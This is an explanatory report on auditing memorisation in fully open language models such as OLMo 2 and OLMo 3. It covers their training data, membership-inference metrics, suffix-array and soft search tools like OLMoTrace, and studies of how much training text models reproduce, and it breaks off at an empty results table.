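# Auditing memorisation with fully open training data: OLMo 2 and its successors from pre-training to post-training

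## What does a fully open model release, and what counts as memorising it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from trillions of words of training text, and it can repeat some of that text. Researchers call this memorisation. It matters for copyright and privacy, and for testing models, since a model that has memorised the answers to a test will score well whether or not it can solve the problems.

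Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders who study memorisation usually have to guess which texts went into a model. A few groups publish the text along with the model. OLMo 2, a family of fully open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is among the most complete of these releases. To audit memorisation in OLMo 2, a researcher can look up whether a sentence that the model produced occurs in its training data, find the stage of training at which the sentence entered, and check whether later training removed it.

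### Tokens, likelihood and the three stages of training

A language model works on tokens: short strings, often a word or part of a word, into which a program called a tokenizer cuts the text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all the tokens before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

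log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This sum is the log-likelihood of the passage. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the passage has probability 0.04 and a log-likelihood of about −3.2, or −1.07 per token. The closer the figure is to zero, the more predictable the passage is to the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the log-likelihood of the training text. In that sense all training pushes towards memorisation. But the 7B version of OLMo 2 has about 7 billion weights and its pre-training text fills 22 trillion bytes, so the model can hold only a small part of that text word for word.

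*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained OLMo 2. Pre-training comes first and uses 90 to 95 per cent of the computation. Depending on its size, the model trains on roughly four to six trillion tokens of mostly web text. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, rises for the first 2,000 steps and then falls slowly along a cosine curve.

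In mid-training, the learning rate falls linearly to zero while the model trains on a smaller selection of better web pages, reference works and mathematics. Other language models wrote much of the mathematics. Although this stage is short, the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, rose from 24.1 per cent after pre-training to 67.5 per cent after mid-training. The mid-training data included GSM8K's training questions and synthetic problems modelled on them, but not its test questions. An audit can investigate whether such a gain comes from skill or recall.

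Ai2 ran mid-training several times from the same starting point, shuffling the data differently each time, and averaged the weights of the resulting models. The 7B base model is the average of three runs on 50 billion tokens each. The 13B and 32B base models are each the average of four runs, three on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. Because the last step in producing each released base model is averaging rather than training, it is harder to say exactly when the model learned a passage.

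Post-training then turns the base model, which merely continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. It has three parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token prediction to example prompts with the desired answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two answers to one prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, a benchmark for methods of detecting training data, describe where OLMo 2's pairs came from: 20 outside models and early versions of OLMo 2 wrote the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded them.
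- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provides prompts and a way to check the answers. The model writes its own answers, and a program rewards the ones that pass the check.

In RLVR, the model has no written solution to imitate, so it is less clear than in SFT what it would mean to memorise an example.

### Open weights and open data

An open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2, is one whose weights anyone can download but whose training data are wholly or partly unpublished. Even the amount of data is uncertain for Qwen 2.5, whose developers gave a maximum of 18 trillion tokens but, as Walsh and colleagues note, declined to give the count for each model size. Anyone can compute the probability that an open-weight model gives to a newspaper article, but a high probability is hard to interpret because nobody outside the company can look up whether the article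 was in the training data.

A fully open model comes with its training data, code and recipe as well as its weights. For OLMo 2, Ai2 published the datasets for every stage, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, the training logs, and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor can use two checkpoints to measure the probability the model assigns to a passage before and after training on it, instead of inferring the change from the finished model.

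The training code matters because searching the data files cannot show which strings were left out of training. Ai2 had found that long repeated strings in the data were often associated with sudden spikes in the training loss (the negative log-likelihood, averaged over tokens). It therefore removed documents with 32 or more successive repeats of a short string, and added a safeguard to the training program that detects such strings as the data loads and leaves them out of the loss. A string that the safeguard caught is still in the corpus, but the model was never trained to predict it.

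An auditor who works with checkpoints also needs the order of the training documents and the random seeds (the starting numbers for the shuffling) that produced it. The OLMo 2 paper's opening summary of the release lists data, code, recipes, logs and checkpoints, but not the order or the seeds, so an auditor should expect to reconstruct the order from the code and its settings. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark in which Kim and colleagues used the training order of the first OLMo. They took texts from before training step 100,000 as the ones a checkpoint had trained on, and texts from between steps 400,000 and 500,000 as the ones it had not. Both groups came from the same corpus and differed only in their place in the order.

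### What OLMo 2 trained on

Walsh and colleagues list the following data for pre-training and mid-training (T, B and M stand for trillion, billion and million). The mid-training figures describe the pool from which Ai2 drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens.

| Stage | Source | Kind of text | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | DCLM-Baseline | Web pages | 3.71T | 2.95B |
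| | StarCoder, filtered | Code | 83.0B | 78.7M |
| | peS2o | Academic papers | 58.6B | 38.8M |
| | arXiv | Scientific papers | 20.8B | 3.95M |
| | OpenWebMath | Web pages on mathematics | 12.2B | 2.89M |
| | Algebraic Stack | Mathematical proofs and code | 11.8B | 2.83M |
| | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic | 3.7B | 6.17M |
| | **Total** | | **3.90T** | **3.08B** |
| Mid-training | DCLM-Baseline, filtered again | Higher-quality web pages | 752B | 606M |
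| | peS2o | Academic papers | 58.6B | 38.8M |
| | FLAN | Instructions with answers | 17.0B | 57.3M |
| | Math Mix | Mostly synthetic mathematics | 10.7B | 21.4M |
| | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic | 3.7B | 6.17M |
| | Stack Exchange | Questions and answers | 1.26B | 2.48M |
| | **Total** | | **843B** | **732M** |

The pre-training and mid-training totals overlap, so they cannot be added to give a corpus of 4.7 trillion tokens. Ai2 selected the mid-training web pages from the pre-training web pages and reused peS2o and Wikipedia unchanged. Only FLAN, Stack Exchange and the Math Mix are new sources, and together they hold about 29 billion tokens, 3.4 per cent of the mid-training pool. If a passage appears in the mid-training web pages, the model had very likely already trained on it in pre-training, so the match alone cannot show which stage led the model to memorise it.

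Other published sizes for the same corpus go as high as 6.6 trillion tokens. The 3.90 trillion figure counts each token of the pre-training mix once, while the figures of 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion for the 7B, 13B and 32B models count all tokens processed, including repeats and all the mid-training runs. The 13B model went through the pre-training mix roughly one and a quarter times and the 32B model about one and a half times, so both processed some documents twice. The 3.90 trillion tokens can also be reported as 3.48 trillion words or 22.38 trillion bytes.

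The small mid-training sources are repeated more. The 50-billion-token sample contains the Math Mix once, the 100-billion sample twice and the 300-billion sample four times. The 13B model's four mid-training runs therefore used each Math Mix document ten times in total, though no single run used it more than four times before the runs were averaged. The 50-billion sample took only 3.2 per cent of the filtered web pages, so any given page was probably not in the 7B model's mid-training.

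Post-training data are counted in prompts, and the sets differ between model sizes. The next table combines figures from Walsh and colleagues with those Shi and colleagues collected from the released files and documentation.

| Model | Pre-training tokens | Mid-training runs | SFT prompts | DPO prompts | RLVR passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | about 4T | one of 50B | 866,138 | 378,300 | combined set, then MATH |
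| 7B | 3.90T | three of 50B | 939,344 | 366,700 | combined set |
| 13B | 5T | three of 100B, one of 300B | 939,344 | 377,700 | combined set, then GSM8K, then MATH |
| 32B | 6.06T | three of 100B, one of 300B | 866,138 | 377,900 | combined set |

In the SFT column, the 32B model's file is smaller than the 7B model's because Ai2 made it later and applied two more filters. Ai2 removed prompts that mention a date cutoff, because models trained on them made up cutoff dates. It also sampled five answers to each problem in two synthetic mathematics sets and dropped the problems with no majority answer. An auditor who checks the 32B model against the 7B model's file would wrongly count about 73,000 prompts as part of its SFT data, many of them presumably synthetic mathematics problems.

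The developers' inventory does not exactly match what went into training. The OLMo 2 paper lists 939,104 prompts for the larger SFT file, but the file Ai2 released contains 939,344. The difference of 240 is the size of the smallest of the file's 19 subsets, so the paper's figure may omit that subset. The paper also lists CodeSearchNet, a small collection of code, under the Math Mix, but according to Shi and colleagues the final training did not use it. These errors are small, but they are a reason to audit against the files rather than the paper's tables.

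The RLVR set combines the training questions of GSM8K, those of a harder collection called MATH, and prompts with instructions that a program can check. Every GSM8K prompt begins with the same eight worked examples, and every MATH prompt with the same three. If a text search matches one of these examples, it has found text shared by thousands of prompts, so the match gives no information about any particular prompt.

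Some material also appears in more than one training stage. GSM8K's training questions are in both the Math Mix and the RLVR data. FLAN supplied 17 billion tokens to the mid-training pool and about 90,000 prompts to SFT, and the 7B and 13B models' DPO sets reuse about 117,000 SFT prompts. Asking at which stage the model learned a given text assumes that the text appeared in only one, which is often false for instruction data and mathematics.

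### Other fully open families

Pythia, a suite of models from 2023, came with its training data but was only pre-trained. The first OLMo, from 2024, had no mid-training, and only its 7B version was post-trained. Walsh and colleagues also count Amber, MAP Neo, DCLM and SmolLM among the fully open projects of those years.

OLMo 3 followed OLMo 2 in late 2025, in 7B and 32B versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that covers every stage and checkpoint. It also describes a new stage between mid-training and post-training, in which the model trains on long documents, many of them scientific PDFs, so that it can handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. The family then splits into three branches. The first writes out its reasoning before it answers, the second answers directly, and the third goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For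 the third branch, Ai2 removed any reinforcement-learning data that overlapped with the pre-training and mid-training data, so that researchers can study the effect of reinforcement learning by itself.

For OLMo 3, Ai2 published both the pools of cleaned source text and the mixes on which the models actually trained. The pre-training pool contains 9 trillion tokens, and the mix about 6 trillion. The two are easy to confuse, but a passage found only in the pool is not training data, even if it is an exact match.

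Shi and colleagues' statement that only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 give complete access to all three stages is doubtful as a general claim, though it holds against the alternatives they name, which are GPT-NeoX, Pythia and the first OLMo. Ettinger and colleagues also class Stanford's Marin, the Swiss Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open, and under that heading they compare post-trained versions of Apertus and K2-V2 with their own model. Shi and colleagues themselves chose SmolLM2-1.7B as a model from outside the OLMo family, partly because its training corpora are all public.

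None of this proves that those families disclose every stage in full, because people use "fully open" loosely. Walsh and colleagues apply the term to the DCLM project's 7B model, but Shi and colleagues found that this model had trained on an undisclosed subset of the DCLM web pages, so they could not use those pages to test it. An auditor has to check whether each model's datasets are fully disclosed at every stage.

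### Memorisation, extraction and membership

In an audit, a model counts as having memorised a training text if it gives that text a higher probability than it would give to comparable text that was not in its training data. A high probability alone is not enough, because any competent model will give a high probability to the months of the year in order, and would do so even if one particular page listing them had been missing from its data. The comparison is usually with a matched control, a text from outside the training data that resembles the tested one in source, length and difficulty.

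Extraction is getting the model to output a memorised text, usually with a prefix test. The auditor gives the model the opening of a training document, say its first 50 tokens, lets the model continue, and compares the continuation with the true one. The result depends on how the model picks its tokens. Suppose a model gives each of the next 50 tokens of a document a probability of 0.9, where a comparable unseen document would get 0.5 per token. If the model always picks the most probable token, it reproduces all 50. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, it reproduces them about once in 194 attempts, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.005. For the unseen document, the same calculation gives less than one chance in a thousand trillion. The text is memorised by any reasonable standard, but a handful of random attempts would most likely miss it, so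 a failed prefix test is only weak evidence that the model has not memorised a text.

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. Texts that were are called members, and all others non-members. Shi and colleagues define the task using a score s(x; M) for a text x and a model M, with x classified as a member if s(x; M) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. The simplest score is the average log-likelihood per token. They assume that the investigator can see the probabilities the model assigns, but not its weights or the training corpus.

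With a fully open model nobody needs to infer membership, since anyone can search the corpus, and the corpus can serve as the answer key for judging inference methods. Yet even with the corpus at hand, membership is not always a matter of yes or no. A news story may be absent in its exact wording while a near-duplicate, a copy with small edits, is there a dozen times. Shi and colleagues settle this with a rule. They take every run of 13 consecutive tokens in a candidate text and compute the share that occurs anywhere in the training data:

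η = (13-token runs found in the corpus) / (13-token runs in the text)

A text counts as a non-member only if η is below 20 per cent. An earlier benchmark, MIMIR, set the limit at 80 per cent, so a text could share most of its wording with the training data and still count as a non-member. The stricter limit is better, but it detects only shared wording, so a paraphrase of training data can still pass with η at zero.

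### Measuring errors

Two rates measure how well a membership test works. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose four members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five non-members score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the test flags three members and one non-member, so its true-positive rate is 75 per cent and its false-positive rate is 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but it also lowers the true-positive rate to 50 per cent.

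The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The two highest members score higher than all five non-members, the member at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the member at 0.3 scores higher than two. The member therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

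Because the AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use in practice, Shi and colleagues also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Even at that rate, most flagged texts can be false positives when members are rare. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 texts, of which 100 are members, and the method finds 20 per cent of the members. It flags 20 members and 495 non-members, so only about one flagged text in 26 was in the training data.

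## How is a model's output searched for in trillions of tokens?

Auditors search a sorted index of OLMo 2's training corpus, because reading the whole corpus each time the model writes a sentence would be far too slow. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build such an index for trillions of tokens. The index can find and count exact strings of any length. Ai2 later used it in a public tool that matches OLMo's answers against the training data.

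### A suffix array for ten words

The infini-gram index is built around a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. Take this corpus of ten words:

> the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept

A suffix starts at each word, which makes ten. In alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | and the cat slept |
| 2 | 2 | cat sat on the mat and the cat slept |
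| 3 | 9 | cat slept |
| 4 | 6 | mat and the cat slept |
| 5 | 4 | on the mat and the cat slept |
| 6 | 3 | sat on the mat and the cat slept |
| 7 | 10 | slept |
| 8 | 1 | the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept |
| 9 | 8 | the cat slept |
| 10 | 5 | the mat and the cat slept |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 7, 2, 9, 6, 4, 3, 10, 1, 8, 5. The index stores only these numbers and the text, since a program can read any suffix from its starting position.

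Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other, so all occurrences of a string lie in one block of rows. To look up "the cat", the program starts near the middle, at row 5. That row begins with "on the mat", which comes before "the cat" alphabetically, so the program can ignore rows 1 to 5. Row 8, the middle of the remaining rows, begins with "the cat". Row 9 does too, but rows 7 and 10 don't, so the string occurs twice, at words 1 and 8. In a real corpus the block may be millions of rows long, and the program also finds its first and last rows by repeated halving.

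This procedure is called binary search. Each step halves the remaining rows, so doubling the corpus adds only one step, and about 40 steps are enough for a trillion rows. Liu and colleagues could count a string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. Their index sorts by the numbers that stand for tokens rather than alphabetically, but the search works the same way. The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for a starting position.

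A match has to be exact, token for token. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, point out that a word directly after a quotation mark can be a different token from the same word elsewhere, so a search for one misses the other. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, avoid this problem by indexing raw bytes instead of tokens. Their index compresses the text and is less than half the size of the corpus, but it is slower to search, taking up to 0.4 seconds for short strings and up to 25 seconds for very long ones.

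### From an answer to a list of documents

An auditor who starts from a model's answer doesn't know which part to look up, so OLMoTrace, the tool that Ai2 offers with its models, chooses the strings automatically. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works for the 32B version of OLMo 2. The index holds 3.16 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from all the training stages. The token count is higher than Ai2's 3.90 trillion for pre-training because the index uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits the same text into more tokens. Ai2 left out the mid-training sources that were already in the pre-training data, so OLMoTrace lists a web page used in both stages under pre-training only.

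Suppose a model had trained on the ten-word corpus and wrote "and the cat sat on the mat". For each word of this output, OLMoTrace finds the longest string that starts there and also occurs in the corpus. It needs only one lookup per word, in which it searches the sorted list for all the output from that word onwards. If the corpus doesn't contain that text, the search still ends at the place where the text would belong in the list, and one of the rows next to that place must begin with the longest match. "And the cat sat on the mat" would belong just above row 1, "and the cat slept", so the longest match from the first word is "and the cat".

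The longest match starting at the second word is "the cat sat on the mat". The matches starting at later words all lie inside this one, so OLMoTrace discards them. The remaining matches, "and the cat" and "the cat sat on the mat", are maximal spans, meaning that neither is part of a longer match. In real answers, a span also can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

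An answer of several hundred tokens has many such spans, and most are stock phrases. OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest. The number it keeps is limited to 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer, which is 23 spans for an answer of 458 tokens. It estimates how rare a span is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Ten tokens that each make up one hundredth of the corpus give 10⁻²⁰, while four tokens that each make up one millionth give 10⁻²⁴, so the shorter span ranks as rarer. Liu and colleagues first kept the longest spans, and when they switched to the rarest, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 49.4 to 52.9 per cent.

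For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if more contain it. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and merges excerpts from the same document. Merged highlights can be misleading. For example, if both spans from the toy example survived the filter, as they might in a longer answer, OLMoTrace would highlight all of "and the cat sat on the mat", which occurs nowhere in the corpus. An auditor has to open the documents to see how much of a highlight each one contains.

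Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard score that counts the words a document shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt and the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.5 seconds on average. Most of that time is spent reading from disk. Each token of the answer requires about 960 reads, because the index has 12 parts and searching each part takes 40 steps of binary search with two reads per step.

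### What a match shows

A match proves that the string is in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as evidence for what the model said or assuming that they caused the model to say it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance, only 63 per cent of those ranked first and 55 per cent of the top five were on the same topic as the model's output.

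The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 32B for a short biography of himself in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. The model wrongly called him a co-founder of one AI company and an employee of another. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about someone else. None of the documents it showed were related to him or explained where the false claims came from.

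Ruckdeschel and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B about vicarious trauma, the distress that can come from working with traumatised people. The answer listed symptoms "such as anxiety, depression, burnout". OLMoTrace found this list word for word, but in texts about perfectionism and doctors' mental health. The researchers then searched the same index by topic. They broke part of the answer into eleven claims and had a language model suggest related terms for each, such as "compassion fatigue". They looked for documents where two of these terms occur close together, and a small ranking model ordered the results. On average, the best OLMoTrace document came only 85th in this ranking. The test covered only one question, and the ranking model was part of their own system, but the top documents they print are plainly about vicarious trauma. A document on the right topic may be more useful for checking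 a claim, but it doesn't prove that the model copied anything.

The absence of a match is weak evidence too, because small edits break up an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed item. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names split the text into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first. On these passages, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point scale of how high each ranked the source.

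To find out which documents influenced an output, a researcher needs the model as well as the text. Influence methods use the model's gradients (the directions in which each training document pushes the weights) to estimate how much a document changed a prediction. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, applied one to Olmo 3 7B and a sample of its pre-training data. The scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so Riedl added them up over 576 combinations of topic and format. Further training to remove the influence of high-scoring topics lowered performance on the matching benchmark more than removing the influence of random documents did, which partly confirms the scores. But the result concerns kinds of text, so an auditor can't use it to trace one sentence to one page.

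### Searching for altered copies

Soft search looks for strings that differ from the query in some words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. For the query "olympics gold medal", it lists the words close to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each with words close to "gold", keeps the pairs that occur, and does the same for "medal". This rules out most combinations early, so 95 per cent of searches through 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 0.3 seconds.

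The score of a match depends mainly on its worst word. If cᵢ is the similarity between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the match, with 1 for identical words, then

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σᵢ (β^(1−cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

"Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have a similarity of 0.85. The formula gives a score of 0.62 for "gold medal" against "bronze medals". Added or missing words lower the score further, though only slightly if they are words such as "the" and "of".

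Soft search can find many matches that exact search misses. In the collection of educational web pages that Yoneda and colleagues searched, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times. But a soft search for the first phrase ranks "olympics silver medalist" above "olympic gold medallist", which differs from the query only in spelling, so somebody still has to read the matches. Yoneda and colleagues also searched for 2,564 test questions from seven benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338 of them as present in the corpus, and soft search flagged 36 more. The researchers read those 36 and confirmed 29, of which 18 had small changes such as an added comma and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

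Soft search matches the query word by word, in order. It therefore misses "United States" when the query has "U.S.", and a sentence with the same meaning but a different word order.

Embedding search can find such copies because it compares whole passages. A model turns each passage into one embedding, and the program measures how far two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

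The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, compared embeddings in this way to look for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions in Olmo 3's data. They embedded all of the post-training data but only 1 per cent of the pre-training data, and even that took two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. For each question, they took the most similar passages and had a language model judge whether these posed the same task.

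The judging was necessary because only 60 to 85 per cent of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. String matching would not have been a substitute, since none of the standard text filters tested removed more than 6.5 per cent of the confirmed duplicates.

Embedding search can also miss copies. One embedding has to represent a whole passage, so a copied sentence in a long page about something else may hardly affect it. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length of the embedding also limits how many different sets of top results a search can return, so some combinations of documents can never come up together, whatever the query. Leading embedding models failed even on very simple questions designed to test this. An auditor therefore can't assume that all copies of a text will be among its nearest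 neighbours. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, the nearest passage was a duplicate for 28 per cent of the problems from the programming site CodeForces, but about three quarters of the problems had a duplicate among the nearest 100.

The next table sets out what each method can be expected to do with different kinds of copy.

| Copy in the corpus | Exact search | Soft search | Embedding search |
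|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, word for word, in a long page on another topic | Finds it | Finds it | Easily misses it |
| One word replaced or a comma added | Finds only the unchanged pieces | Finds it | Usually finds it |
| "United States" in place of "U.S." | Finds only the unchanged pieces | Misses it | Usually finds it |
| Same statement in a different word order | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it |
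| Same task in different words or code | Misses it | Misses it | Often finds it, among many false matches |

### How much do models reproduce without a training prefix?

The prefix test relies on a kind of prompt that few users would type. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared it with more ordinary conditions, using a framework they call PropMe. They tested three fully open base models on the corpora they were trained on:

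- Comma, a 7B model that trained on 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed English text, the Common Pile.
- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after another 30 billion tokens, two thirds of them from a Danish corpus called Dynaword and one third from the Common Pile.
- Olmo 3 32B, whose pre-training corpus is called Dolma 3.

They searched DFM Decoder's output in both of its corpora, which gives four pairs of model and corpus. They tested each pair in five settings. In the first, the model got no prompt except the marker that starts a document. The second used one common word, such as "The". The third used everyday sentences volunteers had written for a language-learning collection, and the fourth used sentences close in subject to the training data but from sources the model had not trained on. The fifth, the prefix test, used the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 randomly chosen training documents.

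The researchers removed every everyday sentence that appeared in the corpus, because it would have turned an ordinary prompt into a prefix test. For Dolma 3, they removed 826 of 2,000 sentences. They then sampled 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each setting and pair, 200,000 in all, and searched the full corpus for each one.

They wrote SimpleTrace, a version of OLMoTrace for large batches, because they found that Ai2 had released only part of the original code. SimpleTrace finds the same maximal spans as OLMoTrace but merges two only if the combined string also occurs in the corpus, so it can't highlight a sentence that the corpus doesn't contain. It also lets spans continue past the end of a sentence and checks whether the corpus contains the whole output. It found the passage in all 360 trial searches for passages taken from the three corpora.

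Barmina and colleagues call a model's tendency to reproduce training text without a training prefix its propensity, and compare it with the result of the prefix test:

PM = fₚ / (fₚ + f_c)

Here fₚ is the amount of reproduction in one of the other four settings and f_c is the amount in the prefix test. A score of 0.5 means the two are equal, and a score near 0 means the model reproduces training text almost only when it gets a prefix. One measure of reproduction is near-verbatim recall, the share of an output's words that lie in long passages shared with a retrieved document, averaged over all outputs and documents. For Comma this was 0.0353 without a prompt and 0.0291 in the prefix test, so PM = 0.0353 / (0.0353 + 0.0291) = 0.548. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.490 to 0.614, which includes 0.5, so this measure shows no clear difference between the two settings. Because PM is a ratio,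 a model that reproduces almost nothing in either setting can also score 0.548.

The share of outputs that contain at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus shows the amounts more clearly. The researchers chose a long minimum because short matches arise by chance. Their own test sentences contained matching strings of seven or eight tokens on average, even though none of the sentences is in the corpora.

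| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Training prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| Olmo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than training prefixes in all four pairs. Related sentences led to more copying than everyday ones, but much less than prefixes. With no prompt, Comma and Olmo 3 produced clearly more long matches than in the prefix test, and DFM Decoder produced about as many from Dynaword. DFM Decoder's figure for the Common Pile was low because it mostly writes Danish without a prompt.

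Most of what the models reproduced without a prompt was text that occurs many times on the web. The researchers looked at 100 outputs per model and setting, mainly those with the longest matches. Comma's outputs were largely software licences, code and pages made from templates. Seventy-two of Olmo 3's outputs were code or coding exercises, and DFM Decoder repeated set phrases from notices in 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. Code also accounts for much of Olmo 3's 41.4 per cent share. Among its natural-language outputs, the share was 8.7 per cent without a prompt and 6.3 per cent with a training prefix.

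Repetition in the corpus probably also explains why a model can copy more with no prompt than when given a training prefix. Without a prompt, a model tends to write the texts that occur most often in its training data, and a randomly chosen training document is usually not one of them. Of the 1,000 documents used for Comma, only 26 had an opening that occurs ten or more times in the corpus. Comma continued those 26 correctly in 48.5 per cent of attempts, against 0.9 per cent for openings that occur once. But repetition does not fully explain Comma's copying. Even when only strings that occur once in the corpus are counted, 6.6 per cent of its unprompted outputs contain a long match, against 5.1 per cent in the prefix test.

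The full-corpus search also exposed a weakness in the usual prefix test, which compares the output only with the document that supplied the prefix. The models gave the true next 50 tokens in 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of attempts, but 9.0 to 13.6 per cent of the outputs contained 50 tokens from somewhere in the corpus. The prefix test would have missed most of the copied text because it came from other documents.

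The study covers only base models, and its test sentences are not a sample of real user prompts. For example, none of the five settings resembles a user naming a book and asking for its opening. SimpleTrace also can't detect paraphrases, so the figures leave out reworded copying.

Because DFM Decoder was trained further from Comma, the study could also measure how much of the old text a model still reproduces after continued pre-training. On the same prefixes from the Common Pile, the share of outputs with a long match fell from 13.6 to 11.4 per cent, and the rate of correct continuations fell only slightly, from 2.15 to 1.93 per cent. When the prompt was a single English word, the share with a long match fell more, from 10.9 to 6.5 per cent. But the continued pre-training used thirty billion tokens, only 1.5 per cent of Comma's original training, and a third of them came from the Common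 Pile again. The experiment therefore can't show how much the model would have forgotten if the new training had included none of the old text.

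## When does a match show memorisation rather than a predictable phrase?

If a sentence that a model wrote also occurs in its training data, the model may have memorised it, or the sentence may be easy to predict. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that generating a string does not prove that a model memorised it, since a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum. Lemley and Cooper (2026) warn in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that researchers who use an invalid extraction procedure can mistake text that a model generated by chance, and never trained on, for memorised text.

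Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more varied text. They count the extra bits that the tested model supplies about a text x:

memorised bits = log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x)

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the tested model has memorised 60 bits of it. If the tested model gives the lower probability, the result is zero. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them, and estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for larger models, OLMo 2 7B can store roughly 3 billion bytes, about one seven-thousandth of the size of its pre-training text.

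This method needs a reference model that predicts text well but hasn't memorised the passage, and such a reference is hard to find for a 32B model. Matched controls avoid this problem because the auditor compares different texts under one model.

### Deleting text and training again

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025; not the group behind infini-gram) tested whether a model can complete text that its corpus doesn't contain. They trained four models, with about 300 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. In a prefix test, they gave the models the first 25 tokens of every training document and had them always pick the most probable next token. The 1.6B model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 documents.

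The researchers deleted these 50-token sequences from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and ran the same prompts again. They repeated this with stricter and stricter filters. The loosest deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. The strictest deleted every 50-token window that shared even one run of five tokens with any of the sequences. These are the results for the 1.6B model:

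| Shared run that led to deletion | Corpus left after filtering | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
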